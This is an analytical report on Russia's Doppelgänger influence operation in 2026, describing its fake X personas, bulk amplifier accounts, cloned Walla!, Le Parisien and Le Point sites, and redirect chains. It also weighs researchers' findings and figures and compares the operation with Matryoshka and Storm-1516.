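# Russia's Doppelgänger operation and the 2026–27 elections in the United States, Israel and France

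## What Doppelgänger is and what Alethea reported in October 2026

Doppelgänger is a covert Russian influence operation that has run since 2022. It is named for its best-known tactic, which is to imitate the websites of newspapers and magazines such as Le Monde and Der Spiegel at slightly different web addresses and post articles that the real publications never published. On 16 October 2026, the American threat-intelligence company Alethea reported a new wave of the operation in *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026). Alethea assessed with high confidence (a rating of the strength of the evidence, not a measured probability) that the operation was targeting the US midterm elections of 3 November. It named two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura, as the operators, and said they were using the same infrastructure to target Israel's election of 27 October and France's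 2027 presidential race. The material was in English, French and Hebrew.

The wave used personas, amplifier accounts and fake news articles. The personas were X accounts in the names of invented people, posing as worried Israelis or angry French voters, and each posted one message. Amplifier accounts, created in bulk, then embedded those messages in posts with no text of their own and posted them in reply threads under politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Many of the messages linked, through several intermediate addresses, to a fake article on a copy of Israel's Walla! News or France's Le Parisien or Le Point. Alethea counted more than 50 personas and more than 1,000 amplifiers, and acknowledged that the individual posts drew little authentic engagement.

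### The company that made the finding

Alethea sells online threat monitoring. The web page where it released its findings, Alethea's *Operation Doppelgänger*, has menus for a monitoring platform called Artemis, an AI agent that helps clients get content taken down, and services for industries from aerospace to retail. Below the summary, the page offers readers a briefing on their own "risk posture". KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) identifies Lisa Kaplan as the company's founder, and she usually explains its findings to the press. UNN's *Russia suspected of an online influence campaign ahead of important elections* reproduces a New York Times passage that calls Alethea an independent company.

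Alethea may be independent, but it sells protection against influence operations, so it gains when they look alarming. It is therefore fair to treat its warnings about what the network might do next more cautiously than its observations of which account posted what and when. The incentive is a poor reason to suspect Alethea of inventing anything, since it published account names, domain names and registration times that outsiders can check.

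Private firms also do more of this work than they used to. Alethea, summarising a CNN investigation, points to the closure of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the US Director of National Intelligence, and to sweeping cuts at the FBI and at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to LB.ua's *Росія активізувала кампанії дезінформації перед проміжними виборами у США* (2026), American officials who had read intelligence reports told the New York Times that they did not know of the particular campaign Alethea described. But the intelligence services had seen both the Doppelgänger network and SDA grow more active before the midterms.

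### From the first clones to 2026

CORRECTIV's *Forged government documents and fake news sites* dates the start of the operation to May 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It dates the first press reports to the end of August, when journalists at the broadcaster ZDF and at T-Online, one of the copied outlets, wrote about the operation. T-Online's story prompted EU DisinfoLab, a European research group, to open an investigation on 30 August with Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that does digital forensics for independent media.

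Qurium's part was to find the sites. Its *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* describes one early lead, a copy of the German tabloid Bild at a domain ending in ".asia". The domain had been registered in July 2022 and placed behind Cloudflare, a service that hides the address of a site's server, but a security certificate revealed the address. Other clones used similarly odd endings, such as ".ltd", ".fun" and ".today", so the team wrote scripts to search those endings for more.

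EU DisinfoLab published the results on 27 September. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) listed 56 look-alike addresses that imitated 17 news organisations. Germany was the main target, since 46 of the addresses copied German outlets, among them Bild, Der Spiegel, T-Online, Süddeutsche Zeitung and Die Welt. The rest imitated the Guardian and the Daily Mail in Britain, 20 Minutes in France, Ansa in Italy, the Reuters news agency, and several Baltic and Ukrainian sites. The fake stories claimed that Ukraine was a corrupt Nazi state and that sanctions on Russia would leave Europeans short of gas, bread and butter.

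On 11 July 2022 the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine warned its readers that an impostor site was running a poll under its name, asking Ukrainians whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Some days later a fake Bild site reported the poll as news to German readers, with an article and a video saying that 68% of Ukrainian respondents wanted to live in Russia. When Qurium examined similar polls on a Bild clone, it found that the results had been written into the page's code before anyone voted, and that they added up to only 95%.

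EU DisinfoLab named the operation Doppelganger, the German word for a person's double, because it cloned websites. (Some publishers spell the name with an umlaut.) EU DisinfoLab did not formally name a culprit. The operators had bought some of the web addresses through a Russian registrar and edited their videos on computers set to Russian, one of them with its clock set to the time zone of Irkutsk, in Siberia, but Alaphilippe and colleagues wrote that they could not entirely exclude a false flag. That December, Facebook's parent company, Meta, attributed the operation to Structura and SDA.

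The researchers called the operation sophisticated but a failure, because most of the reactions to its Facebook pages were fake likes that the operators had bought, and some of the real ones were jokes about being paid in rubles. The operators carried on anyway, as they had after the German press exposed them in August, and over the following years they widened the range of both victims and targets.

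The best record of that growth is EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), an archive the group has maintained into 2026. The operation came to imitate Le Monde and Fox News, and then the French foreign ministry, the German interior ministry and NATO. In November 2023, after blue Stars of David appeared on buildings in Paris, VIGINUM, the French state service against foreign digital interference, detected more than a thousand bots on X helping to spread pictures of them. VIGINUM linked the bots to RRN, or "Recent Reliable News", a pro-Russian site that stores content for the operation.

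Bavarian intelligence later obtained data from two of the operation's servers, covering May 2023 to July 2024. These give a rough map of where the operators put their effort:

| Country | Campaigns on the two servers |
|---|---|
| Germany | 2,250 |
| France | 2,245 |
| Ukraine | 1,339 |
| United States | 1,024 |
| Israel | 221 |
| Poland | 118 |
| Italy | 89 |

The data cover only two of the operation's servers and miss its first year. Even so, France and the United States were among its main targets well before 2026. Israel was a regular but much smaller target, so its prominence in the October wave is the more notable change.

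Governments tried to stop the operation with sanctions, and the US Justice Department moved to seize 32 domains in September 2024. SC Media's *Russian ‘Doppelganger’ influence campaign exposed through internal documents, seized accounts* reported that move alongside an affidavit on the operation's inner workings. The operation continued, and by February 2025 DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) was describing thousands of X accounts that pushed pro-Kremlin posts and links to fake media sites for Doppelgänger and a second Russian operation, Undercut. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) traces bursts of domain buying in mid-2022 and late 2024, and finds that when the operators lose an address, they keep the imitated outlet's name and change the domain ending. In June 2026 Bloomberg published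 an account of a new leak of SDA documents, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026).

### Doppelgänger, Matryoshka and Storm-1516

Alethea described Doppelgänger as the second Russian operation identified as targeting the midterms, after one called Matryoshka. Within a week, researchers had attributed a third set of fakes to Storm-1516. All three operations favour themes useful to Moscow and use X, and the press often confuses them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s “Doppelgänger” network floods France with 200 fake news sites* (2025) applies the name to sites that researchers attribute to CopyCop, another label for Storm-1516, and Novyny.LIVE's *Russian disinformation surges in France, reports show* wrongly calls Storm-1516 "better known as Doppelgänger". The simplest way to tell them apart is by what each one forges, which in Doppelgänger's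 case is news websites.

Matryoshka's operators forge news videos, typically short clips that carry a real outlet's logo and can be watched without leaving the platform. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 such clips under the CNN logo, in which well-known actors appear to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Mother Jones (2026) found its own logo and a fake version of its editor-in-chief in a video alleging that the Democratic National Committee had paid the head of CNN $259 million to promote gender transition among children. The account that posted it dated from 2018, had no followers and had never posted before. Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group that tracks Russian bots, named the operation after the nesting doll because its accounts hide behind one another. Researchers also call it Storm-1679,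 and use the name Operation Overload for a strand aimed at journalists and newsrooms.

Storm-1516 fabricates scandals. Its operators film actors making an accusation, often with the faces swapped by AI, and then get the clip to people who already have an audience. In one case traced by KPBS, an obscure X account posted two videos on 20 October 2026 with a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate, and 15 accounts that look like bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. According to Alethea, one of the two videos had roughly 857,000 views within a day. Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, compares the method to a company paying an influencer to praise its shoes. Doppelgänger's operators had no such help in their October wave and relied on their own accounts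 for volume.

Doppelgänger and Storm-1516 can be hard to tell apart, because Storm-1516 also has websites. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* counts more than 300 fake media sites, and some of the French ones imitate existing outlets. The network fills the sites mainly with text from AI models that it runs on its own machines. A fake news site is therefore weak evidence of Doppelgänger without the look-alike address and the chain of redirects that leads to it. Flooded reply threads aren't conclusive either, because accounts spreading the Storm-1516 video also flooded them.

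It is unclear whether the operations have a common management. EU DisinfoLab lists Matryoshka as a side-operation of Doppelgänger in one passage of its hub, but calls the operational ties between them unresolved in another. It advises caution towards any report that presents all these efforts as centrally coordinated, which seems right on present evidence. This report uses "Doppelgänger" only for the operation that Western governments attribute to SDA and Structura.

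### The three elections

Israel voted first, on 27 October 2026. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats, down from as many as 68 in the previous parliament, and PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026) reports that his Likud party called the election stolen. The opposition won 48 seats and two Arab-led parties won 19, according to the final count in The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026), so no bloc had the 61 needed to govern. Ifrah's *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn* (2026) reported experts' warnings in August that the country was vulnerable to foreign influence campaigns. Alethea's findings appeared 11 days before the vote, and NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026), a Russian-language account for Israeli readers, appeared only the day before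 the vote.

The American midterms followed on 3 November, with every House seat and 35 Senate seats at stake, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil, Colombia, The U.S., Israel*. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. Democrats needed a net gain of three seats to take the House and four to take the Senate, according to IBTimes Australia's *Midterm Election Results by State*, so a small shift in a few places could have decided who controlled Congress. The result was not close, with CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) giving the Democrats at least 54 Senate seats and a projected 251 to 268 in the House.

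France chooses a president in April 2027. Emmanuel Macron, the main target of the French posts, cannot stand for a third consecutive term, so the race is open, and the fake French sites also attack the likely candidates by name. The first posts went out on 7 October, 20 days before the Israeli vote, 27 days before the American one and six months before the French one. Alethea's statement that the operators deployed their cloned sites in the final weeks before three elections is therefore accurate for Israel and the United States, but not for France.

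## Fake personas and hidden amplification on X

Doppelgänger's operators had divided the work between seed accounts (the personas) and amplifier accounts well before October 2026. *Cum încearcă Rusia să influențeze alegerile în SUA*, HotNews.ro's Romanian summary of DFRLab's research from 2024, describes "originator" networks that write many similar posts and "amplifier" networks that spread them in the comments under prominent accounts. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) uses the term "feeder-and-amplifier model", but its feeders are the fake websites.

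### The seed accounts

Alethea says the operators created the seed accounts on 6 and 7 September 2026, a month before the accounts posted anything. Most had Western female names, and many claimed to be Israeli women, according to LB.ua. The accounts posing as Israelis wrote in English, with memes in Hebrew, and those posing as French voters wrote in French.

The accounts made their single posts in three waves between 7 and 9 October, and within each wave they posted in bursts timed to the second. The first wave fell on the third anniversary of the Hamas attack on Israel and on Vladimir Putin's birthday. Alethea mentions both, but the anniversary is enough to explain the timing, since so much of the campaign was about Israel.

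DFRLab's researchers call single-post accounts "burners". They found thousands on TikTok at the end of 2023, according to HotNews.ro, and VIGINUM found others on Facebook. When X removes a burner, the operators lose only one message, and the account has no earlier posts that could contradict its story. But a persona with no past is not very convincing, and dozens of seemingly unrelated accounts posting within the same few seconds look suspicious to anyone who sees them side by side.

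### The amplifiers

The amplifiers were newer and cruder. Over 99% of those that Alethea identified had a bare profile with X's default picture. Most dated from 5 October, two days before the first wave, and every account that Alethea sampled was created within the same 8.5 hours of that day. If the rest were too, someone was opening about two accounts a minute, which suggests a script. The accounts may have come from a supplier, since commercial vendors sell them in bulk. X's location labels put most of the amplifiers in Turkey, though users can mask their location.

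The amplifiers' handles combined a common first name, an American surname and four random characters, as in @JamesWrighnkuy. Several of the seed accounts had similar handles, such as @AnnaEnglisuypc and @AliviaWintsmcv. In all three, the name is cut off after ten letters. Part of this pattern may come from X rather than the operators. Alethea explained in *Writing with Invisible Ink* (2024), its first report on the amplification method, that X creates a handle for each new user from the display name and a string of numbers, and that the user can then change it. Some handles from that year, such as @AlexContre23808, also cut the name off after ten letters, so the pattern is weak evidence about any single account.

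A few amplifiers looked more like real people. They had their own photos, biographies and varied handles, dated from late September, and were registered in India, Singapore and Hong Kong. They spread the same posts on the same schedule as the others, so Alethea suggested that the operators had bought them or already owned them. The operators could also have hijacked them. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) describes a different network of more than 50 accounts, some created around the same time and others apparently hijacked from earlier owners. Hijacking seems less likely in the October case, because the accounts were only a week or two old and hardly worth stealing.

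The operation protects its messages by posting them from seed accounts and amplifying them from others. The amplifiers behave so conspicuously that X's automatic systems soon suspend them. A seed account posts once and does nothing else, so its post tends to stay up while the operators replace the amplifiers. Alethea had already observed this in 2024.

### What a reader sees

On 9 October, a reader scrolling through the replies to a politician's post about an unrelated matter might have seen one from an account with no profile picture and a name like James Wright. The reply consisted only of a quoted post, with a picture, in which a woman who seemed to be Israeli said in a sentence or two how frightened or betrayed she felt. Tapping the quoted post opened the original, which in many cases linked to what looked like a news article.

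Alethea calls this technique Invisible Ink. The amplifier pastes the seed post's link into a reply and adds no text. X displays the link as an embedded copy of the post and counts the reply as a quote-post. The user who receives the reply also gets a notification. In 2024 the amplifiers usually replied to another user's comment further down the thread rather than to the post at the top, so many of these notifications would have gone to ordinary people who had joined the conversation.

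A plain repost would have been almost useless to the operators. According to X's *Repost FAQs*, reposts appear in the home timelines of the reposter's followers. A two-day-old account with an empty profile is likely to have very few. If the amplifier replies to a popular post instead, that post's audience may see the reply.

The replies also inflate the seed post's public numbers. X shows on a post's page how many people have quoted it, so a persona without followers can appear to have started a large conversation. In 2024, Alethea found that English-language seed posts, mostly from accounts with no followers, consistently received about 1,300 or 2,600 reposts, including quote-posts. The second number is twice the first, perhaps because the operators ran a fixed batch of amplifiers over each post either once or twice.

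### Why keyword searches miss it

Researchers and monitoring companies often look for influence operations by searching for words, such as a candidate's name or "sanctions" together with "Israel". According to X's developer guide *Search Operators*, a keyword matches only text in the body of a post. An Invisible Ink reply has no text in its body because the words are in the seed post it carries, so a search returns the seed post once and none of the replies. To the person searching, this looks like one remark by an unknown woman, which gives them little reason to investigate.

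Alethea chose the name for this reason. In the press release for its first report, Alethea (2024) compared the replies to invisible writing because only investigators who know exactly which posts to look for are likely to find them. Once an investigator has a seed post, though, finding the posts that quote it is fairly easy. Every post on X has an identification number, and X's *Quote Posts* describes a query that developers can use to retrieve the posts quoting the one with a given number. Ordinary users can do something similar by hand. Roboin Blog (2026) explained in February that X had removed the "Show quotes" option from its website, but that users could still reach the list through the "View activity" button.

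Alethea's 2024 report described the replies as nearly impossible to find without the seed post's address or the account's name. That is a little too strong, because according to X's current guide, an analyst can combine a filter for quote-posts with a filter for replies to a particular user. This could in principle list every quote-post among the replies to one senator, including those without text. But the analyst has to choose the senator or the thread first, and in October the amplifiers scattered their replies over thousands of conversations.

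### How the technique has changed since 2024

Alethea found 5,314 accounts in its first investigation, in February and March 2024. It described an initial batch of 2,129 in the most detail, and these are the best comparison with the October network.

| | First batch, early 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with original posts | 258 of 2,129 | More than 50, alongside more than 1,000 amplifiers |
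| Original posts per seed account | Mostly one or two, almost always under ten | One |
| Creation of accounts | From November 2023; 65% of those still active came in batches of 100 or more | Seed accounts on 6–7 September; all sampled amplifiers within 8.5 hours on 5 October |
| Profile pictures | 52% cartoons, 22% AI-generated faces, 19% images from other sources | Over 99% of amplifiers had the default picture |
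| Places for replies | Often Ukraine-related accounts, usually mid-thread | Busy threads under politicians, news outlets, sports accounts and celebrity news |

The operators have largely given up on disguising the amplifiers. In 2024 some of these accounts posted a single "hello" or a few inane remarks to seem human, and 129 posed as cryptocurrency enthusiasts, mixing videos in Ukrainian with posts about cryptocurrency. The disguises did little good, since X had put a warning on 2,004 of the 2,087 accounts that were still active, so users needed an extra click to see their posts. If X is going to restrict or suspend an amplifier soon anyway, even a simple disguise such as a cartoon profile picture is probably not worth the effort.

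The operators seem to have chosen a wider range of threads over time. Of the ten accounts that received the most replies in 2024, five covered news about Ukraine, three of them about Odesa. The others included a stock trader and an account about shingles research. Alethea wondered whether the operators had picked the shingles account to reach older people, but could not establish the reason. Doppelgänger accounts were also already joining conversations unrelated to their subject that year. Green (2024), in *Disinformation Nation*, quotes Martin Innes of Cardiff University on the rumours about the Princess of Wales that March, when the accounts joined the discussion and talked about the war in Ukraine.

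The amplifiers have also become faster. In January 2024 three identical posts in Ukrainian went up in the same minute, and about an hour later the amplifiers began reposting them. By the following afternoon the posts had 8,881 reposts, an average of about six a minute, although the reposting came in a burst that stopped abruptly, so the rate during the burst was higher. In October 2026 Alethea reported a sustained rate of 80 reposts a minute.

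Another Russian network, which Alethea described in September 2024, separated posting and amplifying less strictly. Its 77 accounts published 113 original posts, and at least 60 of those accounts also amplified one another. Together they produced about 9,000 quote-posts. The network later added at least 420 accounts that only reposted, which is closer to the Doppelgänger arrangement.

### How many quote-posts there were

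The most widely repeated figure from Alethea's findings, which NEWSru.co.il used to open its story, was 150,000 quote-posts in three days. Alethea presents this figure as an estimate. The figures that rest on direct observation are the numbers of accounts, the roughly 38,000 quote-posts still visible on the seed posts by 10 October, and the rate of 80 quote-posts a minute, which Alethea reported across 15 French seed posts five hours after their publication.

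Each amplifier posted about once every 14 minutes, so 1,000 accounts would produce about 71 quote-posts a minute. Reaching the rate of 80 a minute would take 1,120 accounts, which is consistent with Alethea's rounded count of "1,000+". The 15 French posts were therefore getting nearly all the quote-posts the network could produce at that moment.

The total of 150,000 quote-posts is also plausible, though these calculations don't prove it. At 80 a minute, the amplifiers would have needed about 31 hours to post them, a little under half of three full days. That is about ten hours for each of the three waves, which is consistent with Alethea's finding that the amplifiers were still very active five hours after the French posts appeared. The total also works out to about 3,000 quote-posts for each of 50 seed posts, not far above the higher of the two figures from 2024.

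Alethea's figure of 80 quote-posts a minute, spread evenly over the 15 French posts it describes, comes to 5.3 per post, or one every 11 seconds. Alethea instead writes that this rate was enough to give a single seed post a new amplification every five seconds or so. Quoting all 15 posts that often would have taken 180 quote-posts a minute, or about 2,500 accounts each posting once every 14 minutes. If all the amplifiers had worked on one post, it would have received more than one quote a second. The five-second figure is right only if they were quoting six or seven posts at a time. They may have done so at some point, but 11 seconds is the better figure for the French posts.

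By 10 October, 38,000 of the estimated 150,000 quote-posts, about a quarter, were still visible. Alethea attributes the disappearance of the other 112,000 to suspensions by X. The 38,000 figure is more reliable than the 112,000, which includes any error in the estimated total. If the true total had been 100,000, for example, 38% would still have been visible.

Each account posted at a modest pace. One post every 14 minutes is about 103 a day, roughly a tenth of the 1,000 that X allows. The volume came from the number of accounts. Alethea estimated that each amplifier made about 150 quote-posts in three days. The accounts in the first batch of 2024 had averaged about 146 posts each, but over a period of up to a few months. The figures for both years count the network's posts, whether or not anyone scrolled down to read them.

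### Reposting, spam and activism

Real people also make quote-posts without text, often because the post they are sharing needs no comment, and X lets developers run automated accounts that post weather reports or earthquake alerts. Neither a textless quote-post nor automation by itself proves that an account is inauthentic. X's *Developer Agreement* does prohibit practices such as posting identical content across multiple accounts, which X treats as spam. X's *Authenticity* (2025) also forbids users to mass-register accounts that are not genuine about their source, identity and popularity. The October accounts broke both rules, since the personas misrepresented who was speaking and the amplifiers made the posts look more popular than they were.

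In X's terms, then, the amplifiers were spammers. Commercial spammers use much the same equipment, but usually to sell something, and readers can generally tell what it is. The operators of the October network instead wanted readers to believe that an Israeli woman or a French voter held a certain opinion.

Organised supporters of a cause are harder to distinguish from fake personas, because they may also post the same message in many places at once. DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) describes Words of Iron, a tool for this kind of coordination. Such coordination can be irritating or misleading, but if the participants post under their own names, the number of accounts gives at least some indication of the number of supporters. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which applies to Facebook and Instagram but not to X, is useful here because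 Meta looks for false identities regardless of the content or ideology of the posts.

Some networks fall in between. Ynetnews' *Iran's propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel* describes Isnad, a pro-Hamas operation in which real users from Arab countries work under strict rules that keep them compartmentalised. They published more than 2,300 posts and comments on X in the first ten days of the war that began on 28 February 2026. At 80 a minute, Doppelgänger's amplifiers would have published that many in about 29 minutes. High volume is therefore a useful warning sign of automation, but deceptive campaigns can also post at low volume.

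Suspension by X is also weaker evidence than it looks. In March 2026 a faulty spam filter wrongly flagged real users for about 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and X reinstated 99% of the affected accounts. The case against the October accounts depends much more on their creation dates and posting schedule than on their suspension. A thousand real supporters of a cause would be unlikely to join X on the same day, leave their profiles blank, and then each post someone else's message every 14 minutes.

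## Cloned news sites and the links that led to them

Many of the seed posts linked to articles on cloned news sites, which are made to look like the websites of real outlets. ClearSky, an Israeli cybersecurity company that published its own findings on 20 October 2026, says the clones imitate an outlet's design, logo and layout. All three are easy to copy because every visitor's browser downloads them. DomainTools found that the operators even reuse files from legitimate websites.

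The address is harder to copy, since only one party can hold it at a time. Le Parisien's website is at leparisien[.]fr, but holding that address does not give the newspaper the same name under every other ending, so the operators could register leparisien[.]fans. (Security researchers put the dot in brackets so that nobody opens such an address by accident.)

Doppelgänger's operators also run invented news outlets. Recorded Future's *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network “Doppelgänger”* (2023) links six of these to the operation, including Election Watch, aimed at Americans interested in politics, and Grenzezank, a German site whose name means "border dispute". An invented outlet starts with no reputation, but no real newspaper will notice it and complain. Other operations also invent outlets. Euronews (2025) described a network of fake French outlets, 85 of them still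 active that November. Recorded Future believed a former Florida deputy sheriff was running the network from Moscow.

A hacked site keeps its genuine address, but an intruder has changed the content. A parody may copy a site's look as closely as a clone does, but its makers want readers to get the joke. A case described in The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* seems to be both. Hours after The Insider tied the International Burke Institute to a Kremlin disinformation campaign, somebody replaced the country rankings on the institute's own website with a "Boxer Sovereignty Index" of underwear and signed it "Rotten Reliable News", a pun on the name of the operation's RRN site.

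Many fakes have no website behind them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has counted 906 fake reports that Russian operations have put out in the names of real media since 2022. According to Boursorama's *Euronews, Libération, AFP* (2026), the operators misused logos and graphic styles in every case but only sometimes created a site with a similar address.

### The three clones

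The clones that Alethea found in October imitate the daily newspaper Le Parisien, the weekly magazine Le Point and Walla!, one of Israel's biggest news sites. Doppelgänger had copied all three before. The operators kept each publication's name in the web address but changed the domain ending.

| Outlet | Real address | Earlier clone | Clone in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walla! News | walla.co[.]il | walla[.]re (2024) | walla[.]ist |
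| Le Parisien | leparisien[.]fr | same name, ending in .pm (2023) | leparisien[.]fans |
| Le Point | lepoint[.]fr | lepoint[.]foo (2024) | lepoint[.]fyi |

The older copies were already convincing. In *How a Russian online campaign is exploiting the Israel-Hamas war*, Khatsenkova (2023) found that the Le Parisien clone looked exactly like the original, including the font and layout, but its article accused Macron of having Palestinian blood on his hands. ClearSky's *DoppelgangerNG* (2024) includes samples from a fake Walla! site. All Israel News' *Russian online propaganda campaign to fuel divisions within Israel uncovered* shows a fake page alleging that the CIA was cooperating with Hamas, beside the real page.

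The October articles carried forged bylines of Walla! and Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency. An AFP byline looks normal in a French publication because French newspapers regularly print the agency's reports. It may also be safer for the operators than a particular journalist's name, because the journalist can publicly deny writing the piece.

In 2023, the operators had used journalists' names on a clone of another Israeli news site, Mako. The clone, at mako[.]news instead of mako.co[.]il, carried two articles under the names of real Mako reporters. On a phone, however, the byline changed to Amnon Abramovich, one of Israel's best-known television commentators, beside a picture of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A fake counter displayed more than 50,000 readers for each article.

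The Walla! clone was larger. ClearSky documented at least 76 fake articles on it, according to People and Computers (2026), an Israeli technology site. Walla (2026) reported the same number six days before the Israeli vote. The articles were in Hebrew and covered subjects such as American pressure on Israel and Turkey's military ambitions.

The posts in English linked to articles in Hebrew, which is odd because most Americans who clicked would have needed a translation tool to read them. The operators may not have minded, since a link to an Israeli news site makes a supposed Israeli woman more believable even if nobody reads the article. Still, Israelis were the people best able to read the Walla! clone, even when the post linking to it was meant for Americans.

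### From the post to the article

Alethea divides the route into four stages: the posted link, a cloaking page, a redirect server and the fake article. The browser passes through the middle two automatically, so to the reader it feels like one ordinary click.

If a French voter taps the link in a post about Macron's spending on Ukraine, it leads to one of 16 throwaway domains, whose names may have nothing to do with news. In 2023, for example, Recorded Future found at least 74 posts from a single day that used gmailster[.]com. The throwaway domain keeps the clone's address out of the post, so X cannot stop the traffic just by banning links to the clone. If X bans the throwaway domain, the operators can cheaply replace it.

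In those earlier campaigns, the first site also let the operators control how the link looked. When someone posts a link, the platform builds a preview from a title and picture specified by tags in the page's code. The operators wrote these tags and stored the pictures on telegra[.]ph, a free publishing service, so readers saw a suitable headline and image before their browser reached the clone.

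From the throwaway domain, the browser goes to the cloaking page, where software sends the intended readers onwards and shows moderators and automated scanners something harmless. One way to sort visitors is by country, which the software can usually work out from their IP addresses. In the campaign that included the Mako clone, some German articles opened only in Germany and some Hebrew ones only in Israel. A moderator in another country who checks a reported link may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

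The French voter passes the check and reaches the redirect server, which forwards the browser to the right article. The operators have previously done this with Keitaro, a commercial program that advertisers use to route and count clicks. According to DomainTools, such tools can record where visitors are and which link brought them, so the operators can see which stories attract readers. If the operators lose a clone, they can also use the server to send the links already on X to a replacement without editing the posts.

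The voter ends up on a copy of Le Parisien or Le Point. The web address is the most obvious clue that the site is fake, but it is easy to overlook on a phone.

The operators expect to lose some of their domains, so they put throwaway ones in front, where X can see them. Unlike the clones, these need no design or articles. The general method has been stable for years. HarfangLab, a French security company, identified about 800 X accounts that posted links to first-stage redirect sites over two months in the summer of 2024. During that time the operators kept replacing the domains but did not change the approach.

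All 16 throwaway domains in the October chain led through one cloaking page and one redirect server, so taking down either would have broken every link, at least until the operators set up a new one. Recorded Future saw a similar concentration in 2023, when all the second-stage sites it observed shared one IP address. DomainTools describes an operation that spreads its hosting to reduce single points of failure. That may be true of its websites as a whole, but it wasn't true of the cloaking and redirect steps in the October chain.

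Cloaking also protected only the route from X. The clones themselves were open enough for Google to index their articles.

### The same picture in the post and the article

Alethea noticed that the operators tended to produce posts and articles in matched pairs. Many seed posts, on different topics, used the same picture that led the fake article they linked to. In one example, the picture showed a donkey, the symbol of the Democratic Party, tearing up an Israeli flag.

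The shared pictures suggest that the same team prepared the posts and the articles together. The articles existed only on fake sites, which an ordinary user was unlikely to come across. It is even less likely that dozens of unconnected people found them and posted about them in bursts timed to the second. With a real newspaper, a shared picture would mean very little, since people who share an article usually show its lead picture, often because the platform adds it automatically.

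The matching pictures also help the operators, because a reader who has been redirected through several unrelated addresses sees the same picture at the end and has less reason to think the link went to the wrong place. Investigators can also use the pictures to connect a post with its article, even after the operators have switched off the redirects.

### The wider stock of domains

In March 2026 DomainTools published a map of 48 domains that it connected with the operation. The map doesn't include the three October clones, although the operators had registered all three in May 2025. DomainTools also described two bursts of buying, the later one in 2024, and neither covers those registrations. The map therefore shows only some of the operators' domains, and they may own other clones that nobody has found.

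DomainTools estimates that about 60% of the 48 domains imitate real media, but the share in its own list appears to be nearly 70%, or 33 domains. Of these, 27 imitate German publications, including 12 that imitate Bild, some with misspelled names such as bildd[.]lol and blld[.]live. In contrast, none of the October clones imitates a German outlet, and the operators spelled all the names correctly.

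The 48 domains used 34 IP addresses. Many of the domains were behind Cloudflare, on servers that were mainly in Google's cloud and not noticeably concentrated in Russia. The operators bought the domains from several registrars, typically for one or two years at a time, and hid the buyers' details. DomainTools takes the lack of Russian hosting as a sign that the operators were trying to hide where they were. The hosting is consistent with that, but millions of ordinary websites use the same services, so it is weak evidence of who owns a site.

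Alongside the map, DomainTools recommended looking for new clones in the public logs that record websites' security certificates as authorities issue them. It suggested searching for the kinds of name the operators favour, such as a newspaper's name followed by .media, .agency or .today. A search limited to those endings would have missed names ending in .ist, .fans or .fyi. A publication that watched for its own name under any ending would have had a better chance of spotting the October clones.

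### Seventeen months between registration and use

The operators registered the three addresses on 12 May 2025. Alethea says that they then held the cloned sites in reserve for 17 months, which is about the time between registration and the October posts. That figure is misleading for the Walla! clone, which the operators were apparently using about a year after they registered it. ClearSky documented the 76 articles there between May and October 2026, or three or four a week if the operators published at an even rate.

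Doppelgänger resumed its activity in Israel in October, according to the Israeli news site Davar's summary of a study by the Institute for National Security Studies and the watchdog FakeReporter. This is compatible with ClearSky's finding if the operators spent the summer filling the site and began promoting it heavily on X only in October. They may also have posted in smaller waves before then, since ClearSky found that the links spread mainly through fake accounts on X.

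The two French clones may have stood unused for the whole period, but their registration dates show only when somebody bought the domain names. The buyer could have built the sites much later. Alethea's summary describes the sites both as held in reserve and as "built and maintained for 17 months". Building and maintaining them for that long would have taken considerably more work than keeping an unused domain.

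If the operators did keep the addresses for these elections, they planned ahead, though perhaps not in much detail. In May 2025 they could already know that Americans would vote in November 2026 and the French in the spring of 2027. They could not yet know what the articles would need to say, but they could reserve the addresses anyway because a fake news site can carry any story. LB.ua relays a September 2026 New York Times report, based on secret American assessments, that the Kremlin had approved a new digital campaign to deepen divisions in the United States before the midterms. If that approval was recent, the operators probably used addresses they already had.

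DomainTools lists recent registration among the signs analysts can use to recognise the operation's sites. Waiting more than a year to use an address removes that sign.

The operators may also have had less strategic reasons for buying the addresses. They may have wanted spares, because researchers had exposed their earlier clones and the US government had seized some of their other domains, or they may have planned a campaign that they then postponed. Adevărul's *Rusia imită publicații occidentale pentru a răspândi știri false* reports NewsGuard's finding that Doppelgänger's activity fell significantly after 2024. Over the same period, other Russian operations were expanding, and the number of fakes in the names of real media rose from 44 in the first half of 2025 to 421 in the first half of 2026. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema, summarising an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP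 and the Estonian outlet Delfi, also reports that many of Doppelgänger's sites stopped operating after Western governments intervened. An operation in decline could easily have left some new addresses unused for a year.

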